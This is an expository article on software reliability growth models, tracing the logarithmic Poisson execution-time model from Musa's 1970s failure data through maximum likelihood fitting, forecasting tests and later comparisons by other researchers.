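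All these hours are execution time, but managers need calendar dates. In Musa and Ackerman's sample project, the program ran for only 11 CPU hours in 73 days of system testing, about nine minutes a day. A separate calendar-time component converts execution time to calendar time, and Musa, Anthony Iannino and Okumoto describe it in full in their 1987 book on software reliability. It takes account of the testers, programmers and computer time available, and how much of each is needed to run the program and repair it. The scarcest of these resources limits how fast testing can proceed. In the worked example, the first 10 hours of running produce 55 failures, so the limit would probably be the programmers' time. The 900 hours between 100 and 1,000 produce only 113 failures, so the limit is more likely to be computer time. Managers can use the component to see how much sooner testing would end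 if they added people or machines. If the release date is fixed, they can use it to predict the failure intensity on that date.

### Waiting for the next failure

The probability of running for a further time x without failure is exp(−[μ(τ + x) − μ(τ)]). In the logarithmic model the expression in brackets is a difference between two logarithms, which is the logarithm of a ratio:

μ(τ + x) − μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln[(1 + λ0θ(τ + x))/(1 + λ0θτ)].

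The ratio simplifies to 1 + θλx, where λ is the intensity at time τ. The exponential and the logarithm then cancel, leaving

R(x | τ) = (1 + θλx)^(−1/θ).

The time to the next failure follows a form of the Pareto distribution, which allows for a few very long waits. Economists use the same distribution for incomes because a few are very large. After 1,000 hours in the worked example, the intensity is about 0.05 per hour, and the chance of running another 24 hours without a failure is 0.31. If the intensity stayed constant, the chance would be 0.30.

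As x increases, 1 + θλx grows without limit and the probability of no failure approaches zero, so another failure is certain eventually. In the basic model, that probability never falls below exp(−[ν0 − μ(τ)]).

The next table compares the models at the same current intensity, 0.01 failures per hour, with the same parameters as before. Each entry is the probability of no failure in the period. The last column is for a program whose intensity stays at 0.01.

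| Further hours | Basic | Logarithmic | Constant intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

Over an hour the three columns agree, and no test of that length could distinguish them. Over 1,000 hours the basic model gives a 90 percent chance of no failure, because it estimates a 90 percent chance that no failures remain. The logarithmic model's prediction is much closer to that of constant intensity. Eventual failure is certain under the logarithmic model and under any constant intensity above zero, even one failure in a billion years.

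In the formula, λ(τ) keeps falling while a team waits for the next failure, even though the team has nothing new to repair and the program may not change at all. A possible explanation is that the program's true failure rate is constant during the wait but not known exactly, so a long run without failures is evidence that the rate is low. If the uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution with average λ and standard deviation λ√θ, the wait has exactly the Pareto distribution above. The gamma distribution is a common choice for unknown positive quantities. With θ = 0.02, the standard deviation is 14 percent of the average. Lyu describes a similar idea behind Bayesian models of software reliability, in which confidence grows during failure-free running even if nobody has changed the code.

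*Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?* points out that the mean time between failures is not finite in a bounded model, because there is always some chance that the next failure never comes, but treats it as a meaningful measure for unbounded models. In the logarithmic model, the mean is finite only if θ is less than 1, and it then equals 1/[λ(1 − θ)]. In the worked example, this is only 2 percent longer than 1/λ.

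If θ is 1 or more, another failure is certain but the average wait for it is infinite. This could matter for small programs. In Nagel and colleagues' satellite program, the first seven repairs each cut the failure probability to about a third of its previous value on average, which corresponds to a θ of about 1.1. Under the logarithmic model with that θ, half of all waits would end within roughly 1/λ, but about one in ten would last more than 10/λ, and a few would be so long that they make the average infinite.

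## 1979–1987: fitting the model to Musa's project data

To use the formulas for planning a test, engineers have to estimate λ0 and θ from a record of failures. Musa collected such records in the 1970s and published them in 1979 as *Software Reliability Data*, a report for a data centre at the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. Many early papers on software reliability took their data from the report, but it has become hard to find. Derek Jones asked a system safety mailing list in 2024 whether anyone still had a copy, in a message titled *Musa's report "Software Reliability Data"*. The numbers survive because others reprinted them, for example in Argonne National Laboratory's *Quantitative Software Reliability Analysis of Computer Codes Relevant to Nuclear Safety*, a 1981 study for the US nuclear regulator.

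### Sixteen records

Musa's sixteen records list about 2,800 failures. Eight of the records come from system testing, one from subsystem testing and seven from programs already in use. The systems included military and real-time command and control systems. R Documentation's *dacs*, the help page for a copy of the data in the statistics language R, gives sizes from 5,700 instructions for System 6 to 2,445,000 for System 5. System 5 had 275 programmers and failed 831 times, nearly 30% of all the failures. Three other records come from one program running in slightly different environments, so the sixteen records cover 14 different programs.

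For each failure, the tables give the execution time in seconds since the previous failure and the day it happened. Musa left out repeats of a failure that was still awaiting repair, but counted any new failure that a repair caused.

Such rules can change a count a great deal. Argonne National Laboratory reprints figures from another large project in which different people reviewed the same problem reports, each using their own definition of a genuine software error. Their four totals ranged from 1,138 to 2,707. Musa's records are better than those, and Malaiya, von Mayrhauser and Srimani (1993), in *An Examination of Fault Exposure Ratio*, describe the collection of the System 1 data as carefully controlled.

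The tables leave out how serious each failure was, which input caused it and how the testers chose their test cases, so readers cannot fit a separate curve to the dangerous failures or check whether the operational profile stayed the same. In at least one case, System 5, the developers made design changes amounting to about 21 percent of the source code after the 288th failure. The System 5 record and all seven records from programs in use cover only part of a phase.

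### System 1

Nine programmers wrote System 1, a real-time command and control program with 21,700 instructions. It failed 136 times in 88,682 seconds (24.6 hours) of processor time, spread over 92 days. The first failure came after 3 seconds. The first ten intervals between failures averaged 57 seconds and the last ten averaged 2,495 seconds, but the improvement was uneven. The 125th failure came 10 seconds after the 124th, and the 129th came 6,150 seconds after the 128th.

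The failure data from System 1 clearly support Musa's choice to measure execution time rather than calendar time. Failures per hour of execution fell from 8.8 in the first 73 days to 2.8 in the last 19. Failures per day rose between the same periods, from 1.4 (99 failures) to 1.9 (37 failures), because the testers were running the system much more by then.

Three of the 136 intervals are zero. A Poisson process doesn't produce two failures at the same instant, and rounding to whole seconds should have produced fewer than one zero at these failure rates. Some failures therefore probably came in clusters rather than independently, perhaps because one bad run set off several. Three zeros are too few to affect the fit much.

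### Maximum likelihood

The maximum likelihood method needs a formula for how probable the observed record is under given values of λ0 and θ. Suppose that a program fails n times, at execution times t1, t2, …, tn, and that observation ends at time T. In a non-homogeneous Poisson process, the chance of a failure in a very short interval around ti is proportional to λ(ti). The chance of no failures at any other time contributes a factor exp(−μ(T)). The likelihood of the whole record is therefore

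λ(t1) × λ(t2) × … × λ(tn) × exp(−μ(T)).

It is easier to work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Writing β for λ0θ, the logarithmic model has λ(t) = (β/θ)/(1 + βt) and μ(T) = ln(1 + βT)/θ, and the quantity to maximise is

n ln β − n ln θ − Σ ln(1 + βti) − ln(1 + βT)/θ.

At the maximum, a small change in either parameter makes no difference. Setting the slope with respect to θ to zero gives

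θ = ln(1 + βT)/n.

Doing the same for β, and substituting this value of θ, gives

n/β − Σ ti/(1 + βti) − nT/[(1 + βT) ln(1 + βT)] = 0.

The equation for θ, the simpler of the two, rearranges to μ(T) = n, so the fitted curve must equal the observed number of failures when observation ends. For System 1, it must reach 136 failures at 88,682 seconds.

The equation for β then settles how sharply the curve bends on the way there. Its meaning is easier to see after multiplying by β, dividing by n and collecting terms:

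(1/n) Σ 1/(1 + βti) = βT/[(1 + βT) ln(1 + βT)].

The fraction 1/(1 + βt) is the intensity at time t divided by the initial intensity. The left-hand side is the average of this fraction over the observed failure times, and the right-hand side is the average the model predicts. If the failures came earlier than the model predicts, the left side is larger and β has to increase.

No formula gives β, so a computer tries values until the two sides of the equation agree. For System 1, with β = 0.0002 per second, the left side is 0.337 and the right side is 0.323, so the curve isn't bent enough. With β = 0.00025, they are 0.305 and 0.304. The solution is about 0.000253, which makes θ 0.0232 and λ0 about 39 failures per CPU hour. Each expected failure lowers the intensity by about 2.3 percent, and by the end of the record the intensity has fallen to 1.7 failures per CPU hour.

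The usual large-sample formula gives a 95 percent range for β from about half the estimate to twice it. The final intensity, which is the number a tester needs, has a much narrower range of about 25 percent either way, because different values of β give fairly similar slopes at the end of the record.

More running time would improve the estimates only slowly. At the fitted values, the expected number of failures would reach 272, twice the present number, only after about 600 hours.

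Fitting the basic model to the same record in the same way gives a ceiling of about 143 failures, close to the 142 that Malaiya and colleagues report. The table compares the two fitted curves with the record.

| CPU hours | Recorded failures | Logarithmic model | Basic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 28 | 17 |
| 5 | 75 | 74 | 66 |
| 10 | 93 | 100 | 101 |
| 15 | 116 | 116 | 120 |
| 20 | 129 | 127 | 131 |
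| 24.6 | 136 | 136 | 136 |

The logarithmic curve fits the whole record better, making it roughly a thousand times as probable as the basic curve does. Both models have two parameters, so extra flexibility can't be the reason. But most of the advantage comes from the start of testing, when the program was failing every few minutes and the basic curve was too low. In the last 4.6 hours System 1 failed 7 times, compared with 8.6 failures expected under the logarithmic model and 5.3 under the basic model. Those hours, the ones relevant to the program's later behaviour, don't favour either model.

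### When there are too few failures

The fault counts for System 5 were infinite because the Jelinski–Moranda model gives a finite estimate only when the failure record shows improvement. In *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, a 1986 City University thesis supervised by Littlewood, Abdel-Ghaly points out that without such improvement, repairs have no effect in the fitted model.

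Similarly, the equation for β in the logarithmic model has a positive solution only if the average failure time is earlier than the midpoint of the record. The full System 1 record meets this condition, with an average of 24,750 seconds and a midpoint of 44,341. But a tester who stopped at the tenth failure, after 571 seconds, would have had an average of 303 seconds and a midpoint of 286. The best fit would then have been a constant rate of 63 failures per hour. Extended to the end of the full record, that rate gives 1,553 failures.

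An experienced tester would have known that this was absurd. Campodónico and Singpurwalla (1994), in *A Bayesian analysis of the logarithmic-Poisson execution time model*, developed a formal way to use such knowledge. Like Littlewood and Sofer's method, theirs weights a range of plausible parameter values and revises the weights as data arrive. They derived the starting weights from expert opinion, which for them included published reports of how other programs had behaved. The method required a lot of computation for the time, but Campodónico and Singpurwalla wrote a program that could run it on a personal computer and tried the method on real test data.

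Many testers could guess how many times a program will fail in its first hour and in its first ten hours, though few could name a value for θ. Those two guesses determine both of the model's parameters. For example, 30 failures in the first hour and 100 in the first ten imply a θ of about 0.025 and an initial intensity of about 45 failures per hour. An analyst can also attach a margin of error to each guess, so that less certain guesses get less weight.

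With only ten failures on record, the forecast would then depend mostly on the expert. This is reasonable at the start of an ordinary test, because later failures will correct a bad guess. It is riskier for a program that hardly ever fails, because there may never be enough failures to correct a guess that was too optimistic.

### Predicting the end of the record

Musa and Okumoto also tested how well their model predicted later failures, since a model can fit past failures closely and still forecast poorly. *Criteria for software reliability model comparisons* (1984), which they wrote with Iannino and Littlewood, describes the procedure. The analyst fits a model to the early part of a failure record, extends the curve to the end and compares the predicted total with the actual one. The error is the difference divided by the actual total. Repeating this with more of the record included in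 the fit shows how quickly the forecasts improve.

Musa and Okumoto applied this test to failure data from real projects and compared the logarithmic model with other published models. They claimed that it predicted expected failures at least as well as the existing models and was simpler than any that predicted nearly as well. They later compared both of their execution-time models with others, using data from varied projects and two estimation methods.

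Using two estimation methods was a sensible precaution. Abdel-Ghaly argues that a forecast depends on the model, the method for estimating its parameters and the way of turning the estimates into predictions. A fault in any of these can make the forecast poor, and a test that uses only one estimation method can't distinguish a fault in that method from a fault in the model.

The table illustrates the test with System 1. It gives each model's forecast of total failures by 88,682 seconds, based only on the failures up to the stated point. The actual total was 136.

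| Failures used | CPU hours so far | Forecast, basic | Error, basic | Forecast, logarithmic | Error, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 61 | −55% | 103 | −25% |
| 98 | 11.0 | 105 | −23% | 126 | −7% |
| 120 | 15.7 | 131 | −4% | 139 | +3% |

The logarithmic model did better at all three points, and by a wide margin at the first two. Both models were too optimistic early on, but the basic model was far more so.

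The middle row corresponds to an earlier prediction, because the data Musa and Ackerman used to estimate that 7 failures were still to come match the start of System 1. They also stated, with 95 percent confidence, that the program would reach its release objective in under 10.2 more hours, with no more than 14 further failures. In the full record, the fourteenth further failure came after 3.4 hours, and 34 had occurred by 10.2 hours.

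Musa and Ackerman meant the example to show managers how to use the method, not to test it, and they don't discuss the rest of the record. But it also shows that a 95 percent limit can be unreliable when the model is wrong. The limit allows for chance and for errors in the estimates, but not for the possibility that repairs differ in their effect. The logarithmic model, fitted to the same 98 failures, forecast 28 more, and 38 occurred. The forecast had a standard deviation of about 7, including the uncertainty in the parameters, so an error of 10 is fairly ordinary.

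Musa and his co-authors thought the logarithmic model predicted well, but they still saw uses for the basic model. In their view, the basic model usually gave useful results even when its assumptions failed, and engineers could more easily relate its parameters to a program's size and the way its developers worked. The 1987 book by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto covered both models, and Musa and Ackerman still presented both in 1989.

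### How much the tests could show

Musa and Okumoto tested their own model, partly on data that Musa had collected, using a measure of error they had helped choose. This doesn't make the result wrong. Musa gathered the records before the logarithmic model existed, so he can't have selected them to suit it, and publishing them let anyone repeat the work. But Musa and Okumoto knew the data well when they designed the model, and a formula developed with certain records in mind tends to do well on them.

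The error measure also makes every model look more accurate, because the predicted total includes failures that have already happened. At the 98th failure of System 1, a forecast of no further failures would have put the total at 98, an error of 28 percent. The basic model's error of 23 percent is hardly better. Of the failures still to come, the basic model missed 82 percent and the logarithmic model 26 percent. By the 123rd failure, 70 percent of the way through the running time, even a forecast of no further failures would have been within 10 percent of the total. A small relative error late in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict future failures.

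There were also few projects. Shape of Code's *1970s the founding decade of software reliability research* (2024) praises the technical detail of the 1987 book but regrets that it had to rely on small data sets. New data sets have been slow to appear, and all the public ones are still small enough to print in papers. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) says this slowness is partly because few academics talk to people in industry and because journals will publish yet another variant of an existing model.

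Conditions can also change when a test ends. Argonne National Laboratory reprints a record from the Naval Tactical Data System, a US Navy program, in which 258 days of use passed before the 32nd error appeared. A new round of testing then uncovered two more in 51 days. A curve fitted to the period of use would not have predicted this, because the testing had changed, not the program.

The most serious limit for a question about safety is that the records stop while the programs are still failing fairly often. System 1's final intensity was 1.7 failures per hour according to the logarithmic model and about 0.8 according to the basic one. The logarithmic model, fitted to all 136 failures, predicts that reaching 0.1 failures per hour would have taken another 406 hours of testing and repairs to the causes of about 122 more failures. The basic model, fitted to the same failures, predicts 17 hours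 and 6 failures.

Those 17 hours would probably have been enough to tell which model was closer for this program, because the logarithmic model predicts 22 failures in that time and the other model predicts 6. The published record ends on day 92, with the 136th failure.

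## 1986–2023: tests by other researchers

By 1987 engineers had many models to choose from, and the book that Musa, Iannino and Okumoto published that year discusses 18 of them, according to Shape of Code. Musa and Okumoto had compared models by how well they forecast the total number of failures, but even poor forecasts of the total look good late in a test. Littlewood's group at City University in London instead judged models by how well they forecast the next failure.

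### Scoring each forecast against the next failure

The procedure in Abdel-Ghaly's thesis starts by fitting a model to the early failures in a record and forecasting the wait for the next one. The analyst then adds the actual wait to the data, refits the model and forecasts again. Each forecast gives a probability for every possible wait, but only one wait occurs, so the analyst can't check a forecast on its own and has to pool many of them.

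The u-plot is one way to test a model's forecasts. For each failure, u is the forecast probability that the wait would be no longer than it was. Suppose a model forecasts an exponentially distributed wait averaging 10 hours, and the program fails after 2. Then u is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.18. If the forecasts are right, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth below 0.1 and half below 0.5. If half are below 0.2, failures are arriving sooner than forecast and the model is too optimistic. The plot shows the share of u values below each number, and its greatest vertical distance from the diagonal measures the error.

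Optimistic forecasts at one stage of a test can cancel pessimistic ones at another, so Abdel-Ghaly also looked for trends. He used the Jelinski–Moranda model to forecast the later failures of System 1. Up to about the 90th failure, 24 of 55 u values were above one half, which is close to what a good model should give. After that, only 10 of 46 were, which showed that the forecasts had become much more optimistic.

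The prequential likelihood, an idea from the statistician Philip Dawid, combines a model's forecasts into one number by multiplying together the probability densities they gave to the waits that then occurred. Each forecast uses only earlier failures, so a model can't benefit from hindsight. In the example, the forecast with an average of 10 hours gave a density of 0.1e^(−0.2), or 0.082, to a wait of 2 hours. A forecast with an average of 4 hours would have given it 0.25e^(−0.5), or 0.152, which is 1.9 times as high. Over a hundred failures, such factors can multiply into a large advantage. Forecasts that are consistently wrong in one direction lower a model's prequential likelihood, and so do forecasts that jump about when the program's reliability doesn't.

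Abdel-Ghaly compared ten models, not including the logarithmic model. His results for System 1 are still relevant to it because they distinguish between two ways of improving on the assumption of equal repairs. One is to remove the limit on expected failures, as in James Duane's 1964 model, where they grow as a power of running time. The other is to keep a finite number of faults but let them cause failures at different rates, as in Littlewood's 1981 model.

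| Model | Repairs | Ceiling | Greatest distance in u-plot | Prequential likelihood, relative to Jelinski–Moranda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | Equal | Yes | 0.190 | 1 |
| Goel–Okumoto | Equal | Yes | 0.153 | 5 |
| Duane | Shrinking | No | 0.159 | 140 |
| Littlewood | Shrinking | Yes | 0.081 | 7,300 |

Duane's model did much better than either equal-repair model, but Littlewood's did about 50 times better than Duane's. So on this record, modelling the shrinking effect of repairs correctly mattered more than removing the ceiling on total failures. The rankings changed from one record to another, and Abdel-Ghaly concluded that no model could be trusted on every record.

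Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues (1990), in *Recalibrating software reliability models*, reached the same conclusion and used the u-plot to correct the forecasts. If the model gave each past failure a 20 percent chance of occurring by a certain time, and 40 percent of them occurred by then, the analyst changes the next 20 percent forecast to 40 percent. The correction works when the model is wrong in the same way throughout. It also needs many past failures, so it offers little help with a program that rarely fails.

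In *Software Reliability Prediction*, Brocklehurst (1995) tried eight parametric models, including the logarithmic model, and analysed seven sets of failure data in detail. She advised engineers to run several models, recalibrate them, and use whichever had been forecasting best on their own program, rather than choose one in advance. Her automatic version of this procedure was about as accurate as the best single predictor, which no one could have identified beforehand.

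### Telephone exchanges and Tandem computers

Companies were meanwhile trying the models on their own products. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) describes research at AT&T on applying the logarithmic model to the first period of field use of its large electronic switching systems, which had several million lines of code and had to be extremely reliable. This was a harder setting than most of Musa's records because the aim was to predict how the software would behave for telephone companies, not just how the rest of a test would go. But Musa and Okumoto worked at AT&T, so the company's interest in their model is weak evidence of how it compared with others.

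In 1992 Malaiya, Karunanithi and Verma compared two-parameter models and found that the logarithmic model predicted best. Limiting the comparison to models with the same number of parameters was fair, because a model with more parameters can fit the data more closely without being any closer to the truth.

Alan Wood reached the opposite conclusion in a 1996 study for Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines. He applied growth models to successive releases of the company's software and judged them by how stable their predictions were and how well they matched later events. The simple exponential curve of the Goel–Okumoto model did best. Wood also found that weekly counts were good enough, so testers did not need to keep daily logs of faults and execution time. Raw problem reports served almost as well as confirmed faults, so managers could use the models during a test without waiting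 for programmers to identify duplicates.

### Eight models on fifty data sets

These results came from different programs, measures and fitting methods, so they do not really contradict one another. In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models using defects data* (2013), Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' applied the same eight models to fifty data sets. They searched 2,100 papers and found usable failure data for 38 projects, then collected 12 more sets from the issue trackers of two open-source projects. Of the fifty, 22 came from system tests, 10 from industrial software in use and 18 from open-source software. The logarithmic model was the only unbounded one of the eight.

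Ullah and colleagues first fitted each model to the complete records and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the cumulative count that the curve accounts for. They could fit the logarithmic model to all fifty sets, always with an R² above 0.9. They could fit the generalised Goel model, a bounded model with three parameters, to only 10 of the 22 system tests.

An R² of 0.9 is easy to reach for a count that can only go up. A straight line through the six points for System 1 in the earlier table has an R² of 0.90, even though a straight line means that the program is not improving at all.

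The forecasts were a better test. Ullah and colleagues fitted each model to the first two thirds of the data and extended the curve to predict the rest. The table gives the number of data sets on which each model had an R² of at least 0.9 on the early data and came within 10 percent of the final total.

| Model | System tests (22) | Industrial software in use (10) | Open source (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
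| Logarithmic | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 |

On industrial software, the logarithmic model succeeded on 17 of 32 data sets, compared with 14 for the inflection S-shaped model and 9 for Goel–Okumoto. This is the broadest evidence in the model's favour, but its error at the end still exceeded 10 percent on nearly half the sets. When Ullah and colleagues instead measured the average deviation along the curve, the inflection S-shaped model succeeded on 21 sets and the logarithmic model on 20.

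The logarithmic model did badly on open-source software, usually by predicting too many failures. Ullah and colleagues suggest that users of a new open-source release may take a while to start reporting problems, so the failure rate could rise before it falls. The Gompertz and inflection models, which are S-shaped, allow for such a rise, but in the logarithmic model the failure rate falls from the start.

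The end of the record may matter as much. Each of Ullah and colleagues' data sets covers problems reported against one version after its release. Three versions of the Apache C++ Standard Library came out between May and September 2008. Once users move to a new version, reports about the old one become rare, however many faults it still contains. A bounded model would fit that record well, but its ceiling would mostly reflect how long people kept using the version.

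### Eleven bounded models against eleven unbounded ones

None of these comparisons isolated the effect of a ceiling on the expected number of failures, because the bounded and unbounded models also differed in shape. In *Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?*, Siqiao Li, Tadashi Dohi and Hiroyuki Okamura tried to separate the two effects by building one bounded and one unbounded model from each of eleven probability distributions.

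Let F(t) be the probability that testers have detected a given fault by time t. If the expected number of faults is ν0, the bounded model is

μ(t) = ν0F(t),

which levels off at ν0 as F approaches 1. The unbounded model made from the same distribution is

μ(t) = −ln(1 − F(t)),

which grows without limit as F approaches 1. With the exponential distribution, 1 − F(t) is e^(−bt). The bounded version is then the Goel–Okumoto model, while the unbounded version is μ = bt, a program that never improves. With a Pareto distribution, 1 − F(t) is (1 + t/a)^(−c), and the unbounded version is

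μ(t) = c ln(1 + t/a).

This is the logarithmic model, with c = 1/θ and a = 1/(λ0θ). Every bounded model has one more parameter than its partner, namely the ceiling.

Li and colleagues fitted all 22 models by maximum likelihood to sixteen data sets. Eight recorded the processor time of each failure, and seven of those were Musa's. The other eight gave weekly counts, from sources including Tandem releases, printer software and a NASA-supported project. Systems 2 and 3 from Musa's collection appear in both groups, so the sixteen sets cover fourteen programs.

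To compare models with different numbers of parameters, Li and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the record under the fitted model. A lower AIC is better. An extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC, so it improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1. Only the difference between two models' AICs on the same data is meaningful, since measuring the same times in hours instead of seconds would change each AIC by hundreds of points.

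The next table gives the results for the processor-time records, using the model with the lowest AIC on each side. It also gives each model's mean squared error, the average squared distance between the fitted curve and the actual count.

| Record | AIC, bounded | AIC, unbounded | Squared error, bounded | Squared error, unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1938.2 | 1939.6 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| System 2 | 896.7 | 895.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
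| System 3 | 598.1 | 596.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| System 4 | 759.6 | 759.9 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| System 10 | 721.9 | 726.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| System 17 | 2504.2 | 2503.4 | 47.4 | 63.7 |
| System 27 | 1008.2 | 1007.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Project J5 | 757.9 | 757.0 | 19.0 | 19.3 |

The best unbounded model had a lower AIC than the best bounded model on five of the eight records, although Li and colleagues count only three in their discussion. The logarithmic model was the best unbounded model for Systems 1, 2, 3, 17 and 27, and it beat the best bounded model on all of these except System 1.

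But the gaps are small. A gap of d points corresponds to a factor of e^(d/2) in likelihood, after allowing for the extra parameter. For System 1 the gap of 1.4 favours the bounded model by a factor of 2, and for System 2 a similar gap favours the logarithmic model by the same factor. A single toss that comes up heads is equally strong evidence that a coin has two heads rather than being fair. Only System 10 has a gap larger than 2, with 4.1 points in favour of a bounded model. Over all eight records, the total AICs for the two sides are within 0.2 of each other.

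The logarithmic model won on four data sets because it has only two parameters. A bounded model with three parameters made those data slightly more probable but was penalized for the extra parameter. Mean squared error includes no such penalty, and by that measure a bounded model beat the logarithmic model on all sixteen data sets, though often by a trivial margin. For System 1, the typical distance between curve and count was 2.6 failures for the bounded model and 2.8 for the logarithmic one.

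AIC can separate models when the data do. The logarithmic model's thousandfold advantage over the basic model on System 1 amounts to a gap of about 14 points, since both have two parameters. The best bounded model for that record makes up all of this and a little more. It has the formula

μ(t) = ν0(1 − e^(−bt^c)),

which is the basic model with one added parameter, c, to bend the curve. The System 1 data therefore count heavily against equal repairs but hardly at all against a ceiling. (The same formula is the generalised Goel model that Ullah and colleagues could seldom fit. They used least squares and not maximum likelihood, so its poor showing there may have been partly the fault of the method.)

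### How the clock changed the winner

The weekly data gave clearer results. The unbounded side had the lower AIC on three of the eight sets, by between 1.0 and 2.2 points. The bounded side had the lower AIC on the other five, by 4.7, 12.3, 12.5, 14.8 and 31.0 points, and the last four gaps are too large to attribute to chance. Two of the five were Tandem releases, which agrees with Wood's preference for a bounded curve.

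The results for System 2 depended on how time was measured. Li and colleagues found that the logarithmic model was ahead by 1.4 points on processor times, but a bounded model was ahead by 12.3 points on weekly counts of the same 54 failures. Weekly counts also depend on how hard the testers were working, and a bounded model with an extra parameter can probably fit changes in their effort more easily. This supports Musa's case for using execution time. It also means that an upper limit on failures estimated from calendar data may reflect the test schedule rather than the program.

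### Forecasts made early and late

Li and colleagues then fitted the models to the first 20, 50 and 80 percent of each record and measured the mean squared error of the models' forecasts for the rest. The table shows the number of records on which the best unbounded model had the smaller error.

| Share of record used | Processor-time records (of 8) | Weekly records (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 3 | 7 |
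| 50 percent | 4 | 3 |
| 80 percent | 3 | 1 |

Unbounded models compared best with bounded ones early in the weekly records, when bounded curves tended to flatten too soon. For Tandem's Release 2, in which testers found 120 faults, the best unbounded forecast from the first fifth of the record was typically wrong by 13 faults and the best bounded one by 29. With four fifths of the record, the best unbounded forecast was typically wrong by 6 faults and the best bounded one by 0.6, because the count had nearly levelled off while the unbounded curve kept climbing.

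The processor-time records show no such trend. The logarithmic model's biggest success came halfway through System 17, when its forecasts were typically off by about 7 failures, compared with about 60 for the best bounded model.

These figures are too favorable to both sides, because Li and colleagues chose the model with the smallest forecasting error at each point, and a manager 20 percent of the way through a test can't yet know those errors. With eleven candidates on each side, some will also do well by luck.

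At least one of the published error values also looks wrong. For System 1 at the 80 percent point, the best unbounded model has a reported mean squared error of 820, a typical miss of 29 failures. But the logarithmic model was one of the eleven, and when fitted to the first 98 failures of that record, it missed the final total by only 10. Correcting this value might add one to the unbounded models' late successes.

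How well the logarithmic model fitted the data was a poor guide to how well it forecast. Among the unbounded models, it fitted best on five of the processor-time records, but at the 80 percent point it forecast best on only one, System 3. The fit reflects the whole record, including the many failures at the start, while the forecast depends on the slope at the end. Ullah and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. The logarithmic model fitted every open-source set well but forecast the total accurately for only one.

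### More cautious estimates of reliability

Li and colleagues also used the best-fitting model of each kind to calculate the probability that each program would run without failure for a further period as long as the test. The unbounded model gave the lower probability on 14 of the 16 data sets. They consider the lower estimates an advantage, since optimistic ones are dangerous and testers kept finding faults after the earlier points in each record from which the models had made forecasts.

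The difference is easier to judge in expected failures, which equal minus the logarithm of the probability of no failures. For System 3, which had failed 38 times, the logarithmic model predicts about 15 more failures in the further period and the best bounded model about 6. Their AICs differ by only 1.6, so the record is almost no help in choosing between them. The records stop where the forecasts begin, so no one can check which was closer.

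A model's predictions can also be cautious because it fits the data badly. One set of printer software had 58 faults in 33 weeks of testing. For the next 33 weeks, the best bounded model gives a 96 percent chance of no failures, while the best unbounded model predicts 62. That is more than occurred in the test, so the fitted unbounded model shows no improvement in the software. Its AIC was also 15 points worse than the bounded model's.

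The more cautious forecast can also come from a curve with a ceiling on the expected number of failures. For System 4, the best model on the unbounded side was the Cox–Lewis process, in which the failure intensity is e^(a+bt). If b is positive, the intensity rises and the expected number of failures has no limit, but if b is negative, the intensity decays exponentially and the formula is the same as Goel and Okumoto's, which has a ceiling. The test produced 53 failures, and the fitted curve predicts about 6 more in a further period of the same length, so b must have been negative. The best model on the bounded side also has a ceiling, and its AIC differs from the Cox–Lewis curve's by 0.4, but it gives a 46 percent chance of no failure in that period, compared with 0.3 percent for the Cox–Lewis curve.

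## 1986–2011: why a logarithm, and whether the count is really infinite

A program of finite length can't contain infinitely many faults, yet the logarithmic model puts no limit on the expected number of failures. The logarithmic curve fitted to the failure record of System 1, which had 21,700 instructions, reaches one failure per instruction only after more than 10²¹⁸ hours. The formula can't hold forever, but no real test would run long enough to reveal the problem. The model still needs an explanation of why a program with a finite number of faults would follow a logarithm, and for how long.

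### Faults with their own rates

The most general answer is in Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a NASA report that became a journal article in 1986. Douglas Miller assumed that each fault causes failures at its own constant rate, independently of the others, and that programmers remove it the first time it does so. If fault i has the rate φᵢ, the chance that it is still in the program after τ hours is e^(−φᵢτ). Adding up the faults gives the failure intensity:

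λ(τ) = φ₁e^(−φ₁τ) + φ₂e^(−φ₂τ) + φ₃e^(−φ₃τ) + …

If all the rates are equal, this is the intensity of the basic model. But the list of faults can be infinite, and the program can still fail at a finite rate if the faults' rates add up to a finite number, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … does. Miller allowed that an infinite list may describe the program literally or may be a convenient approximation to a long but finite one.

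Each term in the sum falls smoothly and ever more slowly, so the total does too. The total's successive derivatives alternate in sign for ever, a property called complete monotonicity. Miller also proved that almost any curve with this property is the intensity of some collection of faults. The curve 1/(τ² + 2τ + 2) falls steadily from one half towards zero, but its fourth derivative has the wrong sign at first, so no collection of faults could produce it. The logarithmic model's intensity is completely monotone.

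Miller acknowledged that real programs meet the assumptions only approximately. In experiments at NASA, Gerard Migneault had seen two faults together cause more failures than the sum of what each caused alone. Failure rates also change if the pattern of use changes.

### An even spread on a logarithmic scale

A logarithm appears if the fault rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This means that there are as many faults with rates between 0.01 and 0.1 per hour as between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on down. Let g be the number of faults for each factor of e, about 2.7, in the rate. A narrow band of rates from φ to φ + dφ then contains g dφ/φ faults. Each contributes φe^(−φτ) to the intensity, so the φ cancels and the band contributes ge^(−φτ)dφ. Adding up the bands from the lowest rate, φmin, to the highest, φmax, gives

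λ(τ) = g(e^(−φmin·τ) − e^(−φmax·τ))/τ.

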